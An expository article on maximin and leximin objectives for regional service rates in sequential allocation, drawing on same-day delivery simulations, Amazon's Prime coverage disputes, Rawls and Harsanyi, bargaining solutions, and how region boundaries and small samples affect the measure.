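# Max-min regional service rates in sequential allocation: what the objective asks for and what it costs in total service

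## Service rates, regions and decisions made one at a time

In sequential allocation, a planner shares out limited capacity among requests that arrive over time, and must answer each request before the next one appears. Delivery dispatchers, food banks and vaccination programmes all work this way. The usual aim in commercial delivery is to meet as many requests as possible in total. A planner with a max-min objective instead tries to make the share of requests met in the worst-served region as large as possible.

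Same-day delivery is a simple example of the problem. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, modelled a dispatcher with three or five vans and one depot. Customers order between 8 am and 3 pm. The dispatcher knows roughly how many orders to expect and from which areas, but not when or where the next one will come. When an order arrives, the dispatcher must immediately either promise delivery within four hours or decline. The decision is final, and customers who are declined leave.

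The vans load only at the depot and deliver everything on board before they return, so a new order can join only a van's next trip. Parcels are small enough that the vans never fill up, so the limit is driving time. A van on a long round through a distant suburb may be gone for hours, leaving fewer vans for the orders that come in meanwhile.

### Rates, and how they add up

A regional service rate is the number of requests met in a region divided by the number made there, over a stated period such as a day. The total service rate is the same fraction for the whole area. The worst-off region is the one with the lowest rate. For divisible goods such as food or medical supplies, the corresponding measure is the fill rate, the share of a recipient's demand that the planner meets. A village that asks for 40 boxes of food and gets 30 has a fill rate of 0.75.

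The total rate is an average of the regional rates in which each region counts in proportion to its demand. If region $j$ makes $n_j$ of the $n$ requests and has service rate $r_j$, then $n_j r_j$ of its requests succeed, and

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + \dots + n_J r_J}{n}.$$

Replacing every $r_j$ on the right-hand side with the lowest rate can only reduce that side or leave it unchanged. So the lowest rate never exceeds the total rate, and the two are equal only when every region has the same rate. The highest achievable total rate therefore limits how high a max-min planner can raise the lowest rate. For example, if the vans can reach at most half of the day's orders, no policy can raise the worst-off region's rate above one half.

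The weights also explain how the total service rate can be respectable when one region's rate is very poor. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated cities, one region has about 100 requests a day and the other about 400. When the policy's only objective was total service, it served 5% of requests in the small region and 62% in the large one. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.51. Someone who saw only that figure could tell that the vans were short of time, but not that one region got almost no service.

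### The decision process in words

Operations researchers model this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, in which a planner makes a sequence of decisions and what happens between them depends partly on chance. The state is everything the planner needs to know to make a decision. For the dispatcher, it includes the time, the new order, the orders promised but not yet loaded, the planned route of each van, and a running count of requests made and accepted in each region. The action is to refuse the order or assign it to a particular van. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state the planner could face.

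Researchers compare policies by assigning each decision a number, called the step reward, and looking for the policy with the largest expected sum over the day. The simplest step reward is 1 for an accepted order and 0 for a refusal, so the sum is the number of customers served.

### Why the largest total leaves costly regions behind

With that reward, the dispatcher should accept an order when the expected number of later customers lost is less than one, and refuse it when the number is more than one. Accepting serves one customer now but uses van time that might have gone to later customers.

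The vans of Chen and colleagues travel at 30 km/h and need three minutes to load and three minutes for each drop-off. Serving a single customer 10 km from the depot therefore takes 46 minutes, 40 for driving and six for handling. If eight customers live half a kilometre apart along a route, with the first and the last 2 km from the depot, a van can load, serve all eight and return in 42 minutes. On a busy day, accepting the distant order means losing far more than one later customer, so a dispatcher who wants to serve the most customers in total will turn it down.

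Distance from the depot and low density both make a region slower to serve. Within the cluster an extra customer adds about four minutes because the van is already nearby, but in a thinly populated area there is seldom anyone else to share the trip. The simulations separate the two causes. In the city with 100 and 400 requests, the depot lies midway between the regions, so density alone explains why the total-maximising policy served 5% of requests in the sparse region and 62% in the dense one. In another city, each region has about 250 requests a day but the depot stands inside one of them, and the same policy served 66% of requests in the near region and 27% in the far one. These service rates are for three vans. With five vans and the same objective, the sparse region's rate was 59%, which suggests that the neglect is mostly due to a shortage of vans.

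The step reward does not depend on where a customer lives, so a region can lose out without anyone intending it, only because its orders tend to take longer to serve. Better planning does not fix this. *Fairness Aspects of Selective Customer Acceptance Mechanisms in Dynamic Vehicle Routing* (Soeffker, Ulmer and Mattfeld, 2017) compared a dispatcher who accepts every order that still fits into a route with one who sometimes refuses a feasible order to save time for later ones. The selective dispatcher served more customers in total but spread the refusals less evenly over the area, since planning for a higher total largely means predicting which customers to avoid. Later methods kept the same aim. For example, *Deep Q-Learning for Same-Day Delivery with Vehicles and Drones* (Chen, Ulmer and Thomas, 2019) trained a neural network to choose between a van, a drone and no service, with the number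 of customers served as the only objective.

### Amazon's delivery map in 2016

The best-known real case is Amazon's free same-day delivery for members of Prime, its paid subscription. On 21 April 2016, the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper published an analysis of the service, for which they had entered every US ZIP code into Amazon's eligibility tool and compared the results with census data. Coverage within the city was broad in most of the 27 metropolitan areas with the service, but in six large cities it excluded predominantly black districts to varying degrees. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service ran. Representative Bobby Rush of Illinois entered the full article into the Congressional Record under the title *The Disparate Implementation of Amazon.com's Prime Free Same-Day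 Delivery* (2016).

| City | Main areas without same-day delivery | Amazon's explanation for that city |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | The largely black southern half | None reported |
| Boston | Roxbury, about 59% black, with service on all sides of it | "An anomaly" |
| Chicago | About 472,000 people on the mainly black South Side | Too far from the warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin |
| Dallas | About 590,000 people in the east and south | Distance, and few Prime members |
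| New York | The Bronx and parts of Queens | Warehouses for the Bronx are in New Jersey |
| Washington | The mainly black southeast quadrant | None reported |

Amazon denied that race played any part, and Ingold and Soper found no evidence that it had. In a statement to Fortune (2016), the company listed as factors the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members in an area, and whether carriers could deliver there until 9 pm every day. These are close to the two causes in the simulations, distance and density. Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, stated the objective: "our goal is to serve as many people as we can".

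It is hard to say how far cost explains the map, since Amazon would not publish its criteria in detail. Some of the evidence fits, since mostly white Malibu, at the end of congested roads, had no same-day service either, while black and Hispanic districts south of downtown Los Angeles did. Oak Lawn, a suburb that is about 85% white, fits badly because, as Rush pointed out, it had the service although it is farther from Kenosha than the excluded South Side. Ingold and Soper put the difference at eight miles. Distance cannot explain Roxbury's exclusion at all, though a shortage of members or carriers might. The case also differs from the dispatcher's problem because Amazon drew its map in advance, which amounts to refusing every order from certain ZIP codes whatever the vans are doing that day.

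Amazon changed course quickly after the article appeared. Berman had previously offered no timetable for filling the gaps, but within days the company said it was working with its carrier to reach Roxbury "in the coming weeks" (Business Insider, *Amazon expands same-day delivery to all of Boston*). By 3 May it had made similar promises for the Bronx and the South Side (Cader, 2016, *Bloomberg's Influence*). Then, in a statement that Bloomberg obtained, it pledged to cover every ZIP code in all 27 cities and to open no new region until it had a carrier for every ZIP code there. By then Roxbury already had the service. The speed of the reversal suggests that Amazon could have served these areas earlier but had found it unattractive. The promise about new regions could delay service elsewhere, since a single ZIP code without a carrier would now keep a whole region waiting.

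A later dispute in Washington produced measured service rates, which the 2016 reporting lacked. *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, the DC Office of the Attorney General's press release on its December 2024 lawsuit, alleged that in June 2022 Amazon had stopped sending its own vans to two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River and left their parcels to slower carriers. Here, a request counts as met if the parcel arrives within two days. Between 2021 and 2023, the rate for the whole District rose to more than 74%, while the rate in those two ZIP codes, the worst-off regions, fell by about two thirds, from above 72% to 25% in one and 24% in the other.

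This time Amazon said it acted to protect its drivers, NBC10 Boston reported, and it denied any discriminatory or deceptive practice. The episode is therefore weak evidence that companies favor customers who are cheap to serve, but better evidence of what the law required. The Attorney General accepted that a company may change its operations to protect its staff, but objected that Amazon had hidden the change from some 48,000 paying members. Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026 and agreed that October to pay 8.25 million dollars, according to the official statement that Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *DC AG*. The settlement's safeguards cover what customers must know if Amazon excludes an area again, but set no minimum service rate for any region.

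### Why rates and not counts

Maximising the total number of customers served is the same as maximising the overall share served, because the dispatcher's choices do not change how many people order. The choice between counts and shares does matter when the planner compares regions. Suppose again that the regions have 100 and 400 requests, and for simplicity that the vans can serve any 250 of them. Equal rates mean serving 50 customers in the small region and 200 in the large one, so everybody has a one-half chance of being served. A planner who tried to raise the lowest *count* would instead shift vans to the small region until all 100 of its requests were served. The large region would then have 150 of its 400 requests served, a rate of 0.375. A count depends on a region's size as well as on how well it is served, so a small region can appear badly served even when all its requests are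 met.

### Why one at a time is harder

When the planner knows the stock and all the demands beforehand, and the good is divisible, giving every region the same fraction of its demand maximizes the lowest fill rate. If a van carries 100 boxes of food and three villages want 40, 60 and 100, dividing the stock by the total demand of 200 gives a fill rate of one half, so the villages get 20, 30 and 50 boxes.

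Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, studied the same task when the driver learns each site's demand only on arrival and cannot take back goods already delivered. Suppose the first village asks for 40 boxes. If the other two will want 60 and 100, the right amount to leave is 20. If they will want 20 and 40, the right amount is 40, because there is enough for everyone. A driver who leaves 40 and then meets the large demands has 60 boxes for 160 requests, and the lowest fill rate drops from 0.5 to 0.375. A driver who leaves 20 and then meets the small demands ends with 20 unused boxes that the first village needed. Handing out goods in order of arrival leaves none unused while people still want them, but Gao and colleagues note that it can leave the last recipients with nothing.

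The dispatcher of delivery vans must also accept or decline each order in full, because a parcel cannot be half delivered. When promising a delivery, the dispatcher does not yet know how much van time it will take. The lone customer 10 km away takes 46 minutes, unless a neighbour orders before the van leaves and the two share the drive.

Maximizing the lowest regional service rate makes each decision harder because the best choice may depend on how many orders each region has already had accepted. Suppose the same order arrives from a distant suburb on two afternoons, at the same time and with the same van positions and promised deliveries. A policy that maximizes the number of customers served should make the same decision on both, because past refusals don't affect how many customers the vans can still reach. But a policy that maximizes the lowest rate may need to decide differently if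 the suburb has had eight of its ten orders accepted that day rather than one. It therefore has to cover every combination of regional records as well as every arrangement of vans and orders. Chen and colleagues judged a problem of this size too large to solve exactly, so they trained a neural network to estimate the value of each choice.

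## What maximin and leximin require of service rates

The max-min objective has two versions that differ only in how they treat ties. Maximin compares two sets of regional service rates only by the lowest rate in each. Leximin does the same, but if the lowest rates are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter when the first letters match. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the name "leximin" as shorthand for "lexicographic maximin" (Sen, 1976, *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*).

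Let $r = (r_1, \dots, r_J)$ be the rates that one policy produces in $J$ regions, and let $s$ be the rates that another produces. The lowest rate in $r$ is $r_{(1)}$, the second-lowest is $r_{(2)}$, and so on, with the same notation for $s$. The definitions below follow *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013).

- **Maximin:** $r$ is at least as good as $s$ if and only if $r_{(1)} \ge s_{(1)}$.
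- **Leximin:** $r$ is better than $s$ if and only if there is a position $k$ with $r_{(k)} > s_{(k)}$ and $r_{(i)} = s_{(i)}$ for every $i < k$. If the sorted lists are identical, $r$ and $s$ are equally good.

Consider three regions with 100 requests each and two possible sets of service rates, (0.4, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.6). The lowest rate is 0.4 in both, so they are equally good under maximin. Under leximin the second is better because its second-lowest rate is 0.6 rather than 0.4. A planner who cares only about the total would choose the first, which serves 170 requests rather than 160.

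Maximin ranks (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.9) as equal, although two regions do far better in the second and the other loses nothing. Sen noted that maximin can therefore violate the Pareto principle, by which a change that helps some and hurts no one is an improvement. Leximin always satisfies that principle, but it is not continuous, so a tiny change in one rate can reverse its ranking. It ranks (0.4, 0.9, 0.9) above (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) but below (0.401, 0.5, 0.5). If each region has 1,000 requests, one extra delivery in the worst-off region then outweighs 800 elsewhere. When planners estimate rates from limited data, a difference of 0.001 may well be smaller than the estimation error.

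### Priority for the worst-off region is not equality

A planner can make all rates equal by serving nobody, which sets every rate to zero. Under both maximin and leximin, any policy that serves someone in every region is better.

Maximin and leximin differ from equality in practice when the lowest regional rate can't rise any further. A planner who wanted equality would lower the other regions' rates to match it. Leximin forbids this. Maximin permits it but doesn't require it, since the lowest rate stays the same. Amazon's 2016 pledge to delay service in new regions until it could cover them fully works like an equality rule, because waiting doesn't help a ZIP code without a carrier unless it pushes the company to find one sooner.

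Following either rule can increase inequality as economists usually measure it. Bosmans and Ooghe compare two distributions that, divided by 1,000 to turn them into rates, are (0.010, 0.100, 1, 1) and (0.011, 0.011, 1, 1). The second is better under both rules because its lowest rate is higher. But its Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, is also higher, because the second-lowest rate falls from 0.100 to 0.011.

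### Finding the leximin allocation

If the planner can divide capacity finely, a simple procedure finds the leximin allocation:

1. Raise all the rates together from zero until some region can rise no further without pushing another below the common rate.
2. Freeze every such region at its current rate.
3. Raise the remaining regions together, and repeat until every region is frozen.

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis describe the same sequence as a series of optimisations. The planner first maximises the lowest level, then maximises the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on.

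For example, suppose a planner can meet a total of 120 requests from three regions that make 30, 60 and 90. The planner can reach only 36 of the third region's requests, perhaps because the road there closes at noon, so that region's service rate cannot exceed 0.4.

| Step | Region 1 (30 requests) | Region 2 (60 requests) | Region 3 (90 requests) | Capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all three rates to 0.4 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
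| Freeze region 3, raise the others to 0.933 | 28 | 56 | 36 | 120 |

After the first step, capacity for 48 requests remains. Regions 1 and 2 together make 90 requests and receive 84 deliveries, so each has a rate of 84/90, or 0.933. The leximin rates are therefore 0.933, 0.933 and 0.4. Plain maximin would also permit a rate of 0.4 in every region, which leaves capacity for 48 deliveries unused, or rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.4, which use all the capacity but move two deliveries from region 2 to region 1 compared with leximin.

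Some region freezes in every round because a planner can average allocations. Suppose each rising region could go above the common rate in some allocation that kept the others at or above it. Averaging those allocations, one per region, would put all the rising regions above the common rate, so the planner could have raised that rate further. Since at least one region freezes in each round, the procedure ends after at most $J$ rounds with $J$ regions.

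Averaging fails when the planner must accept or refuse each order whole. If two regions have one request each and the van has time for only one, the planner can raise either region's service rate to 1, but not both. Rates of 1 and 0 are as good as 0 and 1 under leximin. The definitions still apply, but the planner has to compare complete allocations instead of raising the rates smoothly.

### Rawls's principle and its intended subject

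Operations researchers usually trace maximin to the philosopher John Rawls. The survey *Operational Research* (2023), for instance, cites the difference principle from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* as the source. In the revised edition, Rawls (1999, *A Theory of Justice*) states that the better prospects of those at the top are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. Entrepreneurs can justly have better prospects than unskilled workers, for example, if reducing their advantage would leave the workers worse off too.

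Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's basic institutions. He used it to compare what typical members of each social class can expect in rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He set aside the question of how to divide a given stock among particular people with known wants, which he called allocative justice. In that case, he wrote, it is natural to divide the stock according to desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction. A fleet's van hours on a given afternoon are close to such a stock. A planner can borrow the form of the difference principle, but the book gives little direct support for applying it to service rates.

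Rawls also stated the lexical version, citing Sen's earlier work, but thought it unlikely to matter. He expected that in a real society, any large gain for the better-off would come with some way to improve the position of those below. Delivery regions are not always linked like that. In the example above, the spare capacity could not help the region behind the closed road, so the tie-breaking rule determines how that capacity is used.

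His arguments apply unevenly to service rates. In the best known, people must agree on principles without knowing their own place in society. Rawls compared their choice to a rule for decisions under uncertainty, also called maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. He did not think the rule was good in general, but argued that it makes sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with possible outcomes that would be intolerable. A parcel service rarely meets these conditions, because the dispatcher has forecasts, customers value a rise in the service rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and a refused order is seldom a disaster. Emergency food or medicine comes closer, since a very low fill rate could lead to deaths.

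Other arguments do not depend on uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that the principle of justice and the rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". He later defended the principle as a form of reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that this defence takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark. For deliveries, the corresponding argument would start from equal rates and allow some regions higher rates only if the region with the lowest rate also gains. Subscribers who all pay the same fee could reasonably demand this. The argument has less force for people who receive donated food, because they have not contributed to a common service.

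### From two regions to many

Economists have also derived leximin from simpler principles. The most important is Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. Take two regions, $i$ and $j$, and leave all the others as they are. If

$$s_i < r_i < r_j < s_j,$$

then $r$ is at least as good as $s$. In words, it is acceptable to raise the lower of two rates and reduce the higher one, provided that their order stays the same. The size of the loss makes no difference. An increase from 0.30 to 0.31 in one region justifies a fall from 0.90 to 0.40 in another.

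According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which region has which rate. Strong Pareto means that raising one region's rate without lowering any other counts as an improvement. Bosmans and Ooghe obtained maximin by adding continuity and weakening strong Pareto so that only a rise in every rate must count as an improvement.

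Hammond equity concerns only two regions at a time, but applying it repeatedly can justify a large loss in total service for a small gain to the worst-off region. Suppose there are 100 equally large regions, one with a service rate of 0.30 and the rest at 0.90. Under the axiom, it is acceptable to cut one well-served region to 0.40 to raise the worst-off region by 0.0001, and then to repeat this trade with each of the other 98. Anyone who accepts each step has to accept the combined result, in which the worst-off region has risen from 0.30 to 0.3099 and the total service rate has dropped from 0.894 to 0.399.

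Hammond (1979) proved in *Equity in Two Person Situations* that, under standard conditions, a principle of equity for conflicts between two people also governs the choices of a whole society. Sen considered this extension from two people to a society the least acceptable part of leximin. He wrote that one person should hardly prevail against a billion, even if it might seem reasonable to let the worse-off of two people decide. He still found the two-person axiom appealing and thought it a fair criticism of rules based only on the total.

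All these results depend on what the planner can compare. To apply leximin, the planner only has to compare levels, such as whether region A is worse off than region B. Maximising a total requires comparing gains, such as whether A would gain more than B would lose. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived both rules from lists of axioms that differ only in which of these comparisons they allow.

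Of the two results at the start of this section, leximin favours (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) over (0.4, 0.4, 0.9). It still does if the planner replaces every rate $r$ with its logarithm or with $-1/r$, because both preserve the order of the rates. The comparison of totals, however, depends on the scale. The sums of the logarithms are equal, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 are both 0.144, but the sum of $-1/r$ is higher for (0.4, 0.6, 0.6).

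Sen concluded that leximin is easier to defend when people have only a hazy idea of gains and losses. This defence is weak for service rates themselves, since a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is clearly twice a rise from 0.4 to 0.5. It is stronger for how the rates affect customers, because a planner seldom knows how much a refused order matters in each region. Even then, the planner has to compare levels of need, because a region with a rate of 0.5 and plenty of shops may be better off than one with a rate of 0.6 and no shops.

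### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi objected to giving the worst-off this absolute priority in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He described a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the drug because they are less fortunate, even though the first would gain far more. Harsanyi argued that the principle lets any gain to the worst-off person, however small, override any loss to everybody else.

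A delivery example is the simulated city with 100 requests in a sparse region and 400 in a dense one, where maximising total service gave regional rates of 0.05 and 0.62. Serving one more customer in the sparse region raises its rate to 0.06. If that means eight fewer deliveries in the dense region, the rate there falls by 0.02, and many people would accept the exchange. But a max-min planner would also accept it if it meant 80 fewer deliveries, which would leave the dense region at 0.42.

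Harsanyi proposed a different test of impartiality, in which the person judging a society imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in it and chooses the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which is the one with the highest average utility. For deliveries, this means maximizing the total service rate, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the day's customers has a chance of service equal to the share of all requests that the planner meets. This assumes that a delivery is worth the same to everyone. If people in the neglected region need deliveries more, even Harsanyi's observer would give them extra weight.

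Rawls anticipated the objection. He discussed a case in which the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off depends on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices do not arise in a society that also protects equal liberties and fair opportunity, because the gains of the better-off tend to spread there. That may be true of a whole society, but when a dispatcher allocates vans, a small gain in one region may require a large loss of service elsewhere. Planners have to measure that loss, known as the price of fairness, for each service.

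Rawls replied in his 1974 paper that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and pointed out that the same dilemma arises when a country decides whether to put hundreds of thousands of hopelessly ill patients before those who would benefit most. Harsanyi has the stronger argument if "macro" refers only to the number of people. But Rawls's book distinguishes designing institutions from dividing a stock, and that distinction does not depend on size. Neither position supports absolute priority for the worst-off region, because maximin does not cover the dispatcher's problem on Rawls's view and gives bad answers to it on Harsanyi's.

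Sen instead criticized Harsanyi's alternative. Harsanyi had proved that if individual and social preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice under risk, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Sen replied that the utilities in this theorem need not be the welfare levels people mean when they worry about inequality. In his example, one outcome gives two people welfare of 2 and 5, and another gives them 0 and 10. An observer may choose the first despite its smaller sum. If the observer's choices satisfy the axioms, a sum can still represent them, but with different numbers, such as 4 and 7 for the first outcome and 0 and 10 for the second. The theorem therefore does not require a planner to add up service rates. Sen's reply allows a concern about inequality, though not necessarily one that overrides everything else.

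In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the two men disagreed because they started from different moral ideals, not because either made a technical mistake. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal standpoint from which everyone's utility counts towards one sum. If so, further work on decision theory will not settle which rate a planner should maximise.

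A practical response is to limit the priority given to the worst-off. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes a rule for two people that follows maximin until fairness reduces the total too much, then switches to maximizing the total. In versions for larger groups, the planner chooses a margin $\Delta$, and everyone within $\Delta$ of the lowest level is treated as being at that level. With a margin of 0.3, regional rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would count the same as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which brings back the weakness of plain maximin. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) therefore replaces maximin with leximin inside the rule, so that the second-lowest and later levels also count. How well the margin answers Harsanyi's objection depends on the value the planner chooses, and the theory does not supply one.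 Another family of compromises, α-fairness, has a similar adjustable parameter.

### Rates measured against what a region could reach

Comparing raw rates holds every region to the same standard, however hard it is to serve. A planner can instead divide each region's rate $r_j$ by $b_j$, the highest rate that region could reach if the planner ignored all the others, and maximise the lowest value of $r_j/b_j$.

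This idea comes from bargaining theory. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one solution for two parties satisfies their four axioms. It gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible result and makes that fraction as large as possible. As Bertsimas and colleagues set them out, the first three axioms forbid waste, treat the parties alike and make the units of measurement irrelevant. The fourth, monotonicity, requires that the second party not end up with less when new possibilities leave the first party's best result unchanged and allow the second at least as much as before, whatever the first receives.

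John Nash's older solution, which maximises the product of the two utilities, can fail this last test. Suppose two regions can have any rates on or below the straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and from there to (1, 0). The product is largest at (0.75, 0.75). A new road then allows any rates on or below the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). The second region could now have a higher rate at every positive rate for the first, but the product is largest at (1, 0.7), so the second region's rate falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises both rates to about 0.77.

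The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can differ from maximin on raw rates. For example, suppose all the vans together could meet every request in a near region, but only half the requests in a far region. Giving the far region a share $x$ of van time produces rates of $0.5x$ there and $1 - x$ in the near region. Raw maximin makes these rates equal at one third, which requires giving the far region two thirds of the van time. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the time equally, giving rates of 0.25 in the far region and 0.5 in the near region, so each region gets half of its best possible rate.

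With more than two regions, equal fractions can waste capacity. If two regions share a van that could fully serve either one, each gets half. A third region with its own van would then also stop at half, which helps no one. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the idea to any number of parties with a lexicographic rule. In effect, the planner applies raise-and-freeze to the fractions, so the third region rises to its full rate. Bertsimas and colleagues call this normalised version "max-min fairness", so their results apply to raw rates only when every region has the same best rate.

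Whether the normalised rule is fairer depends on why a region's best rate is low. If customers live behind a road that closes at noon, it seems unreasonable to count the missed orders against the planner. But dividing by the best rate also takes service away from those customers. In the example with 120 deliveries, the best rates are 1, 1 and 0.4, and the largest equal fraction is 120/126, or 0.952. Normalising lowers the third region's rate from 0.4 to 0.381 and raises the other two from 0.933 to 0.952.

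The case for normalising is weaker still when the planner caused the low ceiling. Amazon attributed the service gap on Chicago's South Side to the distance from its warehouse in Kenosha. If it had judged its service by what was possible from Kenosha, it would have excused poor service that resulted from its own choice of site.

Region size can also distort the result. Suppose again that vans can serve any 250 of 500 requests, 100 from a small region and 400 from a large one. Alone, the small region could reach a rate of 1, but the large one could reach only 0.625 because it has more customers than the vans can serve. Giving each region the same fraction of its best rate then produces rates of 0.71 and 0.45, although every customer is equally easy to reach. A planner can avoid this by calculating each region's best rate from physical limits such as the closed road, excluding the shared shortage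 of vans. Both regions then have a best rate of 1, and each gets a rate of one half.

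## How the drawing of regions and the counting of requests change the answer

A max-min objective protects only the regions that the planner has defined. Suppose vans meet 60 of a region's 100 requests, for a service rate of 0.6. They might have met all 50 requests from the half nearest the depot and only 10 of the 50 from the far half. Only a planner who treats the halves as separate regions would find a worst rate of 0.2 and so have a reason to send more vans to the far half.

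Splitting a region can never raise the lowest rate. A region's rate is the demand-weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a rate no higher than the whole region's. If every request is its own region, all rates are 0 or 1. All policies that refuse anyone then tie under plain maximin, and leximin selects the one with the fewest refusals, which has the highest total. A single region covering the whole city also leads to the highest total. Leximin gives priority to badly served areas only when the regions are between these two extremes.

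The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people on a map, 28 of whom (54%) receive a negative decision from an algorithm. In one small area the share is 90%, but a grid whose lines cut through that area can split those decisions among several cells whose shares look ordinary. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Disadvantaged Communities Have Lower Access to Urban Infrastructure* (2022), which used squares 250 metres wide, says that small uniform squares reduce the problem but do not remove it.

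Requests can also be grouped by something other than location. Zhou, Sherkat-Masoumi and Bodur (2026), in *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems*, applied max-min service rates to groups defined by how much energy a requested trip needs. A long trip drains the battery, and the car must then charge while other customers wait, so an operator who wants revenue prefers short trips. A neighbourhood with its own station can therefore look well covered while its residents' longer trips go unserved.

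The choice of groups can also change which system looks fairer. *Encouraging Equitable Bikeshare* (Couch and Kitada Smalley, 2019) compared bikeshare systems with and without fixed docks, using the positions of 45,935 bicycles in 73 systems. The dockless systems distributed bicycles more equally by residents' education, but the two types did not differ by socioeconomic class.

Equal rates on two separate groupings do not prevent neglect where the groupings overlap. Suppose a dispatcher serves the city centre only in the morning and the suburbs only in the afternoon. If demand is even, both areas have a rate of one half, and so do both halves of the day, yet no one in the suburbs ever gets a morning delivery. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and proved that checking every such subgroup is computationally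 hard in the worst case. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which standard methods equalised results for the named groups but often left substantial gaps in their intersections.

### Ambulances and scooters

An average over a large region can hide slow service in parts of it, as ambulance response times in England show. When the BBC published average response times by postcode in 2019, South Central Ambulance Service (SCAS, 2019) replied that national targets do not apply to single postcodes. Across its whole region, the Thames Valley and Hampshire, ambulances reached the most urgent patients in an average of 6 minutes 56 seconds, just inside the seven-minute target. But in eight of the region's 43 rural postcodes, the average was above the rural England figure of 11 minutes 26 seconds.

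SCAS pointed out that five of those eight postcodes had fewer than 50 patients, too few for a reliable average. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the other three slow postcodes. The rural average is also an easy standard, since a postcode can beat it and still miss the target by four minutes.

NHS England's *Ambulance trust league table* (2025) still ranks whole ambulance trusts, the bodies that run the service in each part of the country. Multnomah County in Oregon uses smaller zones. It sets separate response targets for urban, rural and more remote areas, and divides the urban area into four to see how each part is doing. Separate targets have the same drawback as dividing a region's rate by its best possible rate, because a rural patient may wait longer before the county counts the response as late.

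Chicago redrew its zones after seeing how companies responded to them. In 2019 the city let ten companies rent out 250 electric scooters each, and required them to place a quarter of their fleet every morning in each of two priority areas. No company did this consistently, although the rule seemed to increase the supply of scooters in those areas, according to the City of Chicago's *Scooter Evaluation Executive Summary* (2020). Even when companies met the requirement, they often put their scooters in a few small parts of a priority area, according to the City of Chicago's *2020 E-scooter Pilot Purpose and Objectives*.

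For the 2020 trial, Chicago divided the priority area into 20 sub-areas and required 2.5% of each company's scooter fleet in every one, which made uneven coverage easier to detect. Streetsblog Chicago's *COVID-19 pandemic likely reduced e-scooter usage* (2021) reported that failure to keep the required share in the sub-areas was among the most common violations. The permanent rules are looser. The Federal Highway Administration's report *Chicago, Illinois Uses Regulatory Approaches to Improve E-Scooter Equity* says they require half of each fleet in ten priority areas but only 3% in each. Companies can therefore put the remaining fifth of their fleet in whichever priority areas they choose.

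### Small regions and chance

Fine partitions have a statistical cost, because the lowest of many noisy rates tends to be too low. Suppose ten regions make 20 requests each, and the vans meet every request with probability 0.5, independently of the others. No region is worse served than another in the long run. On most days, though, at least one does badly by luck. If $X$ is the number of requests met in one region, the lowest count is at least $k$ only when all ten regions reach $k$, so the expected lowest rate is

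$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P(X \ge k)^{10} \approx 0.33.$$

The effect grows quickly as the planner divides the same 200 requests more finely.

| Regions | Requests in each | True rate | Expected lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

These low rates are correct for the one day they record, but they greatly underestimate how well the planner usually serves the worst-off region. A planner who treats them as typical will keep moving vans towards whichever region was unlucky the day before. The calculation assumes that the dispatcher ignores the running rates, but a dispatcher who accepts more orders from a region that is falling behind can offset some of the bad luck.

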